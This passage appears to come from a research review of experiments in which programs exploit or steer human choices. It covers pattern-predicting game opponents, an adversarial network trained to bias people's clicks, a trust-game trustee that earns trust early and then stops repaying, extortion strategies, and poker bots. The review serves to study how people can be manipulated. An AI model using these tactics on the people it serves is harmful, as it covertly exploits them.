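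The order of the moves was more informative. People tended to change their move after a loss or a draw. After losing with rock, they leaned towards scissors, which beats the paper they had just faced. After drawing with rock, they leaned towards paper, which beats rock. Both habits follow from one rule, which is to play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. After a win, following this rule means repeating the winning move, and the participants leaned slightly that way too.

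Anyone who knows that Ben follows this rule can beat him every time. If Ann has just played rock, Ben will play paper, so she should play scissors. Dyson and colleagues stress that some of the effects were small, and real people follow such rules only some of the time. A program has to find out which rules a person is using and notice when the person stops using them.

### A program that tracks levels of reasoning

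Tian and his co-authors built their program on the level-k model. They presented matching pennies as a treasure hunt, in which the program hides a treasure on the left or the right and the person picks a side to dig. The person wins a virtual coin if the sides match and loses one otherwise.

In this version, a level-0 player expects the program to use the same side again, so she digs there. A level-1 player expects the program to predict that she will repeat her last choice and to avoid that side, so she digs on the other one. Levels 2 and 3 extend this reasoning, and a level-4 player makes the same choices as a level-0 player. The table shows what each level implies.

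| Level | Where she digs | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's last side | Stays | Switches |
| 1 | The opposite of her own last side | Switches | Switches |
| 2 | The opposite of the program's last side | Switches | Stays |
| 3 | Her own last side | Stays | Stays |

The program assumes that she follows the rule for her current level 95% of the time and that her level may change between rounds. Four unknown probabilities describe these changes. Two are her chances of remaining, after a win, at a level that stays and at a level that switches. The other two are the same chances after a loss. Each probability can take one of five values from 0.1 to 0.9, which, combined with the four levels, gives 2,500 hypotheses about her.

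After every round, the program multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that hypothesis gave to the player's actual choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the program had put 60% on levels that stay and 40% on levels that switch. If she stays, the probability of levels that stay rises to 97%. The program then uses the probabilities of a change in level to predict her next choice.

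The program does not always act on its prediction. If it puts 80% probability on levels that stay on the same side, it hides the treasure on the other side about 77% of the time. When the model is right, this earns about 0.3 coins per round, whereas a full best response would earn 0.54. The program gives up almost half its profit to make it harder for the person to work out how it chooses.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random. The researchers varied the order and did not tell the volunteers that there were two programs. The predicting program beat 27 of the volunteers, and its average winnings rose throughout the match. The random program's average stayed close to zero.

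A program with the same advantage over every opponent would need to win only about 55% of rounds to finish ahead of 90% of them after 150 rounds. Finishing ahead of most people is therefore different from winning by as much as possible, as described in the first section.

Tian and colleagues also ran their program against simulated players who followed its model exactly, and it won only slightly faster against them than against people. They take this as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about how people choose. It probably does, but the evidence that people reason in levels is weak. In a game with two options, the four levels are the four ways of combining "stay" or "switch" after a win with "stay" or "switch" after a loss, so a program that doesn't model reasoning could track the same habits.

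### A program that counts sequences

*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses Markov models, which predict a player's next move from a fixed number of her previous ones. A model with a memory of two moves records what she played after each pair of moves, such as rock then paper. If she has usually followed rock then paper with scissors, the model predicts scissors the next time she plays that pair.

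A model with a longer memory can detect more elaborate habits but has fewer examples of each. In 300 rounds, each of the nine possible two-move sequences comes up about 33 times on average, while each of the 243 five-move sequences comes up only about once. Wang and his co-authors therefore ran five models side by side, with memories of one to five moves. In every round, the program used whichever model would have scored best over the previous five rounds, so it could adapt within a few rounds when a player changed strategy.

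Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds for money. Eleven of them faced a version with ten models that looked back over ten rounds. The program beat more than 95% of the students, and its average lead was about 37 points. In its most lopsided match it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47. One student beat it by four points, which could easily be luck.

The program combined several models because the best memory length varied greatly from one student to another. But combining them may have lowered its score. For the eleven students who faced ten models, Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored by itself in the same rounds. The model with a memory of four would have averaged 48 points, compared with 36 for the full program. This evidence is weak, because there were few students and they were reacting to the full program's moves, but it suggests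 that five or ten rounds are too few to tell which model is best.

### Choices that look random and are still predictable

In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) tested whether people become less predictable when a program punishes their patterns. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, first tried to produce 200 random choices of rock, paper or scissors. They then played 200 rounds against a program that searched their past moves and results for patterns, and afterwards tried again to produce 200 random choices. The researchers warned roughly half of the students that the program would try to predict them and that they had to be as random as possible to win.

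Wong and her co-authors measured randomness by how far a compression program could shorten each student's sequence. Such a program replaces repeated stretches with short codes, so a patterned sequence shrinks more than a random one. They compared the students with 1,000 sequences from a standard pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random. During the game, the average score in both groups fell inside the range that contained 95% of the computer's sequences. Before and after the game, the students' choices were more compressible. The warning made no detectable difference.

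The paper concludes that people's choices in a competitive game can be statistically indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers. Yet only 3 of the 51 unwarned students and 4 of the 48 warned ones beat the program. Everyone started with 100 points, and the two groups finished with averages of 76 and 79.

These results are compatible because the compression test uses only the player's own moves. Suppose Ann chooses heads or tails at random and Ben always copies her previous choice. Ben's sequence is as random as hers, so no compression program could shorten it, but Ann can predict his every move. The program in this experiment similarly used the results of earlier rounds, which the compression test left out.

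The test was also lenient because it compared the average of about fifty students with the range for single random sequences. Averages of fifty random sequences would vary only about a seventh as much. The experiment is good evidence that the students' sequences became harder to compress when they had an opponent, but not that the students became unpredictable.

The students may have been easier to beat because they had half a second to make each choice and received the same course credit whether they won or lost. Some may have thought the program was too good to beat. Still, the result most relevant to the argument about AI is how little the warning helped. Students who knew that their opponent was modelling them, and knew the correct defence, did about as badly as students who knew neither.

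Rhesus monkeys also respond to being exploited. In a matching-pennies experiment that Dyson and colleagues describe, monkeys chose close to the equilibrium only when the computer tracked their choices and took advantage of them. When the computer chose at random, they departed from the equilibrium, which did not make them win less often.

### Changing the pattern

A larger experiment suggests that people keep some of their unpredictability. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,370 online volunteers to play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a simple neural network. The network predicted each player's next move from both sides' last two moves and adjusted itself after every round. The researchers analysed 298 people who finished and seemed to be paying attention. On average,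 these players won 15.4 fewer rounds than they lost, with a standard deviation of 28.1. If the results followed a bell curve, about three in ten finished ahead of the program.

The researchers then looked for 54 simple rules in each player's moves, such as following a win with the move that would have beaten the winning one. Over a whole game, players appeared to follow each rule about as often as chance would predict. Over shorter stretches, many players followed a rule closely and then dropped it. For a few rounds after such a change, their results against the program improved sharply, because the program had learned the old rule and had to learn the new one.

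Arai and colleagues conclude that people imitate randomness by switching between rules. When they tested their method of detecting switches on simulated players whose true switching times they knew, it produced many false alarms. But when they applied it to simulated players who chose at random, they found far fewer switches and almost no improvement after them. The improvement in people's results is therefore unlikely to come from the method itself.

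Exploiting people's errors works only if they keep making errors while they lose. These players did, but they replaced one error with another. A program that learned quickly could still exploit these errors, though it would gain less than it would against a player who never changed.

People also differed in which rules they used, and these differences correlated weakly with their answers to a questionnaire on autistic traits. Fifteen people played the game twice, about ten minutes apart, and their habits in the first game were only modestly related to those in the second. A record of someone's previous game would therefore help a program only a little.

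The table compares the average advantages in these experiments. The lead is the number of rounds the program won minus the number it lost.

| Program | People | Rounds per person | Average lead per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagelbarger's machine | Not stated | 9,795 in total | 6.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 52 | 300 | 12 |
| Wong and colleagues, no warning | 51 | 200 | 12 |
| Wong and colleagues, with warning | 48 | 200 | 11 |
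| Arai and colleagues | 298 | 300 | 5 |

Ann gains 20 pennies per hundred rounds from Ben when he shows heads 60% of the time. These people were harder to exploit, losing about as much as Ben would if he showed heads between 53% and 56% of the time and Ann knew it. They were at least this predictable, since a better program might have found patterns that these ones missed. The largest and most varied sample had the smallest losses after a full-length game, but the researchers had left out inattentive players, who tended to lose by more.

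### When people beat the program

Some programs designed to exploit people gain no advantage. Dyson and Asad (2021), in *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments*, tested a computer that took a person's last three moves and, over the next three rounds, played the moves that would have beaten them. People won 34.2% of rounds against it, slightly more than the third expected by chance. The strategy depends on people repeating their last three moves, which people trying to win at rock-paper-scissors mostly do not do.

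Economists' standard models of learning in repeated games did little better. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, fitted two of these models to records of people playing each other, then had new people play against the models. Both models choose actions with some randomness, favouring those that have earned well in the past. When a person strayed from equilibrium, the models reliably moved towards the best response, but too little to profit. In six comparisons, the models never earned significantly more than people in the same role, and in two they earned significantly less.

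A program that reacts strongly has the opposite problem of being exploitable. Fictitious play is a classic rule that always gives the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Because that average changes slowly, the rule often repeats the same action for long stretches, and a person who notices can take advantage. In a 1967 experiment by Messick, which Shachat and Swarthout review, people earned substantially more than the value of the game against fictitious play, and even more when it remembered only the last five rounds. People also generally outplayed other versions of the rule in later experiments. Tian and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem by adding randomness to their program's choices.

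People need time and a fairly obvious pattern to exploit a computer. Erik Brockbank and Ed Vul programmed computer opponents with regularities that ranged from simple to complex. According to a summary by Arai and his co-authors, people exploited some regularities far better than others, and their advantage typically appeared only after tens of rounds. In a 2004 experiment, Shachat and Swarthout had a computer play one action more or less often than its equilibrium rate of two thirds. People began to exploit the computer only when it deviated from that rate by more than 15%.

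People exploit even a strong pattern only partly. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), a computer playing rock-paper-scissors followed a fixed rule in 70% of rounds, such as moving from paper to rock and from rock to scissors, and chose at random in the rest. Someone who knew the rule could have won about 80% of rounds. Forty people won 49.4%, and forty others who faced the same kind of opponent in a second experiment won 47.4%. Both groups achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. Eight people in the first group and ten in the second did no better than chance in either of their two blocks of 90 rounds.

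Across both experiments, people made the best choice 60% of the time after a win, 50% after a draw and 43% after a loss. Losing seems to make it harder for people to act on a pattern they have partly learned. If the same is true when they are losing to a program that exploits them, they will find it hardest to work out what the program is doing when they most need to. This is a guess, because the computer in these experiments did not respond to people's choices and was not designed to exploit them.

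### What students playing for pennies can show

Most of the participants were university students with little money at stake. Wang and his co-authors paid students according to their scores, a stronger incentive than most of these experiments offered. A student who chose at random would have earned about 50 yuan on average, including a participation fee. The average student lost about 5.5 yuan of that to the program, less than a dollar. People might concentrate harder if they stood to lose a month's wages. The available evidence does not show much effect of money, but the amounts tested were tiny. Sundvall and Dyson found no difference in play between rounds for points alone and rounds worth ten pence a point.

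People with more at stake could also use a die or another random device instead of trying to be random in their heads. A student who rolled a die before each round would have broken even, on average, against every program in this section. The experiments measured how well people randomize without such aids, but people preparing for an important contest could use them.

The programs also needed many rounds with immediate feedback. They learned from 150 to 300 choices by the same person in the same situation, and rivals in business or war seldom provide that. A program could start with a model trained on other people's games, but that would help only to the extent that people share habits, and the memory length that worked best varied widely even among students at one university.

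These games do not test whether exploiting people's errors can avoid the difficulty of computing an equilibrium, because the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is easy to compute. In a large game, people could not work out the right probabilities for randomizing their moves, which would leave them more exposed. But the program would have far less data on each situation, as DBBR had on late raises in poker.

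## Experiments in steering people's choices outside zero-sum games

In rock-paper-scissors, a program gains only what a person loses, and the person can avoid losing on average by choosing moves at random. Most selling, hiring and bargaining is not zero-sum. A seller gains little from a customer who chooses at random, and a customer who feels cheated can walk away, leaving both sides worse off. To exploit someone in such a setting, a person has to steer them towards a particular choice. A record of their habits may not be enough, because the person steering them needs to know how they would react to treatment they have not had before.

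### An adversary trained on an imitation of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that search for ways to steer people's choices. Using records of how people behave in an ordinary version of a task, they trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory forward from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice. They then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, to steer its choices by trial and error. This took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run on people, so real people faced the adversary only after it had been trained.

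In the first task, a person chooses between two squares a hundred times and sees after each choice whether it earned a cent. Before every choice, the adversary decides whether to place a reward on one square, both or neither. Its goal is to make the person pick one square, the target, as often as possible, but it has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on records of 484 people, then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the imitation.

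The adversary works largely by hiding rewards, since people see only the result of the square they choose. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square right after each such try.

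The second task tests self-control. People see 350 signals and must press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which makes up a tenth of them. The adversary could choose only when the rare signals came, and it never saw how the person was doing. After training on a model that imitated 770 people, it moved more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who faced its schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under a random schedule. Two extra errors in 350 signals is a small effect, though reordering signals gives an adversary few ways to cause errors.

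*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed how these adversaries work by fitting networks with only four internal units to behaviour in both tasks. It then calculated the networks' fixed points, the preferences a network would settle on if it received the same input repeatedly. In the two-square task, the adversary significantly changed only the fixed points for unrewarded choices. For one square, the log-odds rose from −0.24 to +1.11, equivalent to a probability rising from 44% to 75%. The fixed points for rewarded choices showed no detectable change. The adversary therefore seems to act on how people respond when they go unrewarded, which fits its tactic of hiding rewards. In the self-control task, responses to both kinds of signal changed.

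George and colleagues also found that a person's starting point predicted how far the adversary would shift it, with a correlation of −0.60. They suggest that monitoring these shifts could reveal manipulation before it shows in behaviour. But if they measured each shift from the same noisy starting point, the noise would produce part of that correlation.

An adversary has much less effect on a kind of learner it wasn't trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on Q-learning, a standard formula that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. It got Q-learners to choose the target 73% of the time, but got a model that imitates people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people got Q-learners to choose the target 55% of the time.

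### Models against intuition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) devised the two-square task for a competition, which they announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether a mathematical model of choice steers people better than a psychological rule of thumb does. In one track, entrants fixed all the rewards in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. In the other, a program could adapt to each person's choices. Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein simulated several schedules against a Q-learner. The table shows how often the learner chose the target.

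| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapted to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first, the other square's last | 55% | not tested |
| Optimized for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |

The correct model beat the rule of thumb easily, and the wrong model did slightly worse than it.

With real people, however, the most effective entry in either track used no mathematical model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning algorithm, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so anyone who stays with the target can spot a pattern and follow it. If a person tries the other square, the pattern stops until they commit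 to the target again. The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points more than under the best fixed schedule.

According to *Behind RaCaS*, a post by one of the designers, the idea came from colleagues who had tried earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The post also reports that a fixed schedule the team designed by intuition reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner of its track.

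RaCaS and the trained adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues reached nearly the same figure on the same task, though the comparison is loose because they faced different people. Still, the adversary, a network trained on the records of hundreds of people, did no better than RaCaS, which relied on a good guess about why people keep clicking. An exploiter with enough knowledge of psychology may therefore need little data to start with. Better results than either might be possible, since several details of RaCaS were arbitrary.

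People who faced RaCaS lost little, collecting about 25 rewards on average, which is what random clicking would have earned. Those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, so a strong preference for one square cost three or four cents.

### Earning trust and spending it

The third task of Dezfouli and colleagues involves a real conflict over money. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee can return any part of the tripled amount.

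If both sides cared only about money and each knew this about the other, the trustee would return nothing in the last round, so the investor would send nothing. The same reasoning would then apply to the ninth round and every round before it, so the investor would never send anything. This equilibrium is easy to compute, and it leaves the trustee with nothing. If the investor sent everything in every round, the two would have 600 units to divide.

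People played as investors and the program as trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation of investors on 232 people whose trustee chose repayments at random. One adversary then learned to maximize its own earnings and played against 209 people. It earned significantly more than the random trustee, but the random trustee is a weak comparison because it gives back half of what it receives on average. The adversary made high repayments in the early rounds, up to 75% even to people who had sent little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Ann used the same tactic against a mean-based learner in the game that Deng and colleagues constructed.

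A second adversary learned to equalize the two sides' total earnings. In games against 155 people, the final gap was significantly smaller than with the random or selfish trustee. When an investor sent 10 units, the adversary returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each side with about 20. People sent it more as the rounds went on. A model of how people come to trust can therefore be used to cheat them or to help both sides earn more.

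### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The selfish trustee depends on people not foreseeing what it will do. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that can stay profitable even when the other player understands them. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these strategies use only the result of the previous round, yet enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs.

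Suppose that Ann and Ben each earn 30 cents in a round if both cooperate and 10 cents if both defect, while a lone defector earns 50 and a lone cooperator nothing. A round can end in four ways:

1. Both cooperate.
2. Only Ann cooperates.
3. Only Ben cooperates.
4. Both defect.

Ann's strategy consists of her probabilities of cooperating after each result, p₁ to p₄. Let w₁ to w₄ be the shares of rounds with each result over a long game.

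Ann cooperates in a share w₁ + w₂ of all rounds. Apart from the first round, which hardly matters in a long game, every round follows one of the four results, so the same share must also equal p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

(p₁ − 1)w₁ + (p₂ − 1)w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄ = 0

Ben influences the shares, but Ann alone sets the four numbers that multiply them. She can make each number proportional to

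(a − 10)/3 − (b − 10)

where a and b are what she and Ben earn from that result. This quantity must then average zero over the game. If A and B are their average earnings per round, it follows that

B − 10 = (A − 10)/3

With 3/130 as the constant of proportionality, Ann's probabilities are as follows.

| Last round | Ann earned | Ben earned | (a − 10)/3 − (b − 10) | Ann's chance of cooperating next |
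|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 30 | 30 | −13.3 | 69% |
| Only Ann cooperated | 0 | 50 | −43.3 | 0% |
| Only Ben cooperated | 50 | 0 | 23.3 | 54% |
| Both defected | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

For every cent Ben earns above 10, Ann earns three cents above 10. If he always defects, they both end up with 10. If he always cooperates, he earns 19 and she earns 37, more than the 30 she would get from steady mutual cooperation. Ben therefore does best by cooperating every time and accepting a bad deal. Ann needs no model of Ben to enforce this ratio, but to profit from it she has to assume he will follow his financial interest.

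A generous version of the strategy uses 30 instead of 10. If Ben always cooperates, both players earn 30. If he sometimes defects, both earn less than 30, and Ann's shortfall is three times his.

### How people treat an extortioner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a program that used one of four strategies. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. The strong extortioner used the probabilities in the table above. In the mild versions, the two players' earnings were less unequal.

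| Program's strategy | Students | Program's earnings per round (cents) | Its earnings if a student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 | 30 |

The extortioners finished ahead of every student they faced, but they made less money than the generous programs, which usually finished behind their students. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with an extortioner and 68% with a generous program. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

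Refusing cost the students who faced the strong extortioner about 6 cents per round, since they earned about 13 cents when steady cooperation would have earned them 19. It cost the program 18. This three-to-one ratio comes from Ann's strategy, which earns her three cents for each cent Ben earns, so she loses three for each cent he gives up.

Hilbe and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to a wish for fairness, which more than half of the participants said had affected their decisions. They think it unlikely that the students were slow to learn that cooperating would earn them more, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. Slow learning may still have contributed, though, because the generous programs were easier to learn from. After a round in which both sides defected, the extortionate programs never cooperated, so a student who tried cooperating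 earned nothing in that round. The strongly generous program cooperated 36% of the time in the same situation.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports a later experiment in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. After they had learned the game, people cooperated about equally with the extortionate and generous programs. More than half of the extortioners ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Longer play gives people time to learn which choices earn them more. They may also see little point in punishing a machine, which would make it easier for a program to exploit them than for another person to do so.

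People who play the extortioner usually need an extra advantage to profit from it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than generous players did. They earned more than generous players only when the researchers added a €10 bonus. Their partners gave up earnings by refusing to cooperate, but the extortioners were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

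D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. This counts against the idea that exploitation can replace equilibrium analysis, because here the game's equilibria determined whether exploitation worked.

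### Refusal as a defence

In matching pennies, Ben cannot hurt Ann by hurting himself, because she gains every penny he loses. Outside zero-sum games, a player can lower the other's payoff by giving up some of his own, and the ultimatum game is the simplest example. Ann proposes how to divide ten coins, and if Ben refuses, neither gets anything. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* (2024) describes the game as an established way to study altruistic punishment, in which people give up some of what they have to oppose unfairness.

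If Ben cares only about coins, he will accept a single one, and if Ann knows this, she will offer him no more. If she knows that he refuses anything below four, she will offer four. A reputation for refusing therefore earns him three extra coins, even though each refusal looks irrational when it happens, because he turns down money and gets nothing in return. Here a more accurate model of Ben leads Ann to offer him more, whereas in matching pennies it only helps her take more from him.

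The students in Hilbe's experiment had the same kind of protection. A program that could predict their supposedly irrational reactions and was built to maximize its own earnings would have used strong generosity, the most profitable of the four strategies. The students who faced that strategy earned about 28 cents per round, more than twice as much as those who faced strong extortion.

This protection does not work against an opponent who would rather finish ahead than earn more, or one who never adjusts to being punished. It also requires people to notice that someone is treating them unfairly, and those who followed the pattern in RaCaS had little reason to suspect it.

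The ability to leave protects whichever player has better alternatives, and this may be the extortioner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) includes a treatment in which a more powerful player could have a partner replaced. Thirteen of the 29 powerful players behaved like extortioners and earned 27.1 cents per round, while the rest earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned only 16.1 cents, yet they cooperated at least as often as the other powerful players' partners. This is consistent with fear of replacement keeping partners from retaliating, but the powerful players chose how to behave, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

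People may also want an extortioner to represent them. According to *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), participants voted for representatives who pushed other groups to contribute to a common goal while their own group contributed less.

### Bargaining with a model of people

A program that negotiates has to predict which offers people will refuse. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, studied this in a three-player game in which players move across a board of coloured squares by spending chips of matching colours. Two proposers each offer to swap chips with a responder, who can accept one offer or neither. The proposers don't know each other's chips, so each has to guess what the other will offer as well as what the responder will accept.

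Ficici and Pfeffer fitted models of both roles to games among 69 people, then built two kinds of agent. An imitator makes the offer a person would be most likely to make. A best responder makes the offer that should earn it the most, given what the models predict about the other two players. They tested three versions of each on 59 new people, using 45 starting positions. The table shows total results, with the most successful version of each kind.

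| Proposer | Offers accepted | Points gained by the proposer | Points gained by the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Best imitator | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best of the best responders | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The best responder made aggressive offers. It gained about 103 points from each accepted offer, compared with 67 for the imitator, but people rejected so many that it scored less overall. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that their model of how people respond to offers did not generalize well to the new group and led the agent to expect that people would accept greedy offers. The imitator used the same model, but it had also learned that people are reluctant to make such offers. A best response is especially sensitive to this kind of error because it favors offers whose chance of acceptance the model overestimates.

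The proposers' own earnings differ by only 164 points, or two or three accepted offers, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the experiment gives no sign that best responding to a learned model beats behaving like a person. An imitator also had to understand the game fairly well to succeed, since the simplest one, which ignored the other players' reasoning, gained only 574 points. Designers of programs for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, also found it useful to keep their agents close to human play.

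### How far small, fixed tasks generalize

The adversary in the two-square task controlled every reward and saw every choice. The person had no other source of information and did not know a program was steering the rewards. An online platform that sets prices and ranks results has some of that control, but a rival company or government usually has much less.

Influence is far weaker in less controlled settings. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a different default option. After correcting for the tendency to publish only successes, the meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn against dismissing nudges too soon, because people who design harmful ones may take advantage of the belief that nudges don't work. That is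 a reasonable concern, but nobody has shown that RaCaS would work outside the laboratory.

The training method also needs suitable data. Dezfouli and colleagues had records of hundreds of people performing each task in its ordinary form, and they acknowledge that a model that imitates people becomes unreliable when an adversary pushes them into situations the data do not cover. No comparable records exist for a crisis that happens once in a generation, so an exploiter would have to rely on general knowledge of people, as the designers of RaCaS did.

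None of these programs could talk to people, and arguments or promises might steer people further than rewards do. The experiments also limited people's defences. Hilbe's students played for about an hour and could not talk to one another, even afterwards, so anyone who had met an extortioner could not warn the others.

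## Matches between game-playing programs and human experts

Professional players have spent years removing weaknesses from their game, so they are much harder to exploit than students playing for a few dollars. Programs have still beaten professionals at poker, Stratego, chess and Go, mostly without modeling their opponents.

A program can beat an expert by exploiting the expert's habits, playing close to an equilibrium, or choosing better moves. One can usually tell which it did by looking at the program's design, but not from the winning score.

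### Two-player poker

Programs first beat professionals at two-player limit Texas hold 'em, the version with fixed bet sizes, when Polaris won in 2008. In 2015 Cepheus essentially solved that game, using more than 900 processor-years of computing. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount they have, which makes the game vastly larger. Programmers shrank it by treating similar hands and similar bets as identical, then computed an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. The program Claudico lost heavily to a team of professionals at no-limit in 2015.

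The table shows programs' results since then, in big blinds won per hundred hands. Professionals consider a win rate of 5 sizeable, and a player who folded every hand would lose 75.

| Program | Year | Human opponents | Hands | Program's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | A team of professionals | 80,000 | −9.1 |
| DeepStack | 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 49.2 |
| Libratus | 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 |
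| Pluribus, one copy against five people | 2019 | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Pluribus, five copies against one person | 2019 | 2 professionals | 10,000 | 3.2 |

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that computes an approximate equilibrium for the next part of the hand each time it has to act, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. It looks only a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates what every possible hand will be worth after that. The network learned from about 11 million randomly generated poker situations, with no records of human play. The short lookahead cuts the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further to about ten million, which a single gaming graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

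For every hand an opponent could have, DeepStack keeps a limit on how much that hand should be able to win, and it looks for a strategy that respects all the limits at once. It doesn't use his betting to estimate which cards he holds, so it doesn't need a record of his style. Moravčík and colleagues prove that this method comes as close to an equilibrium as desired, given an accurate network and enough computing time. The proof doesn't cover the version that played the professionals, because that version considered only a few bet sizes.

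Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the 3,000 hands the researchers asked for. After a statistical correction for luck, DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by significant margins. It also led the last by an estimated 7 big blinds per hundred hands, but that lead could have been due to chance.

Libratus won by a smaller margin than DeepStack, but against stronger opposition. Its designers, Brown and Sandholm (2017), point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game. The four professionals who faced Libratus specialized in it, and they shared a $200,000 prize pool, with more for those who did better. Libratus beat each of them over 20 days. It had prepared a strategy for a simplified game by playing against itself, and during play it computed a more detailed one for the later betting rounds.

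Libratus used data about its opponents mainly to find gaps in its own strategy. In the early rounds, its prepared strategy covered only certain bet sizes and treated any other bet as a nearby one, so the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each night the program selected bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from any it had prepared for, then computed near-equilibrium replies to them. Brown and Sandholm say that these repairs work against every opponent, but concede that one type, which assumed that opponents would use only the new bet size, was "more risky and even exploitative". Libratus used it only against players who chose that size most of the time. Brown and Sandholm otherwise avoided exploitation because it would have made Libratus exploitable.

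### How far poker programs were from equilibrium

Programs that approximate an equilibrium can still be very far from one. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an informed opponent could win from leading programs of the Claudico era. No computer can calculate a perfect response in a game this large, so they used a simpler method called local best response. The method is given the probability that the program takes each action with each hand. It uses the program's bets to infer which cards the program probably holds, then chooses the action that would be most profitable if nobody bet again. A perfect response would win at least as much on average, so the result is a minimum estimate of the program's exploitability.

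| Program | Minimum loss to an informed opponent, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 468 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 402 |
| Act1 (2016) | 330 |
| Folding every hand | 75 |

Against such an opponent, each of these programs would have done far better by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where fewer than 2.4 big blinds per hundred hands separated the top three. Slumbot also beat Act1, although Act1 was less exploitable on this measure. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the weakness to grouping similar hands. An opponent who knows exactly what he holds can profit from a program that treats similar hands of its own as the same.

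The professionals who beat Claudico won 9 big blinds per hundred hands, a small fraction of what local best response won against programs of similar design. The comparison is rough because nobody tested Claudico itself with local best response. But it suggests that experts who have to learn a program's weaknesses by playing it find only a small part of them in a few weeks.

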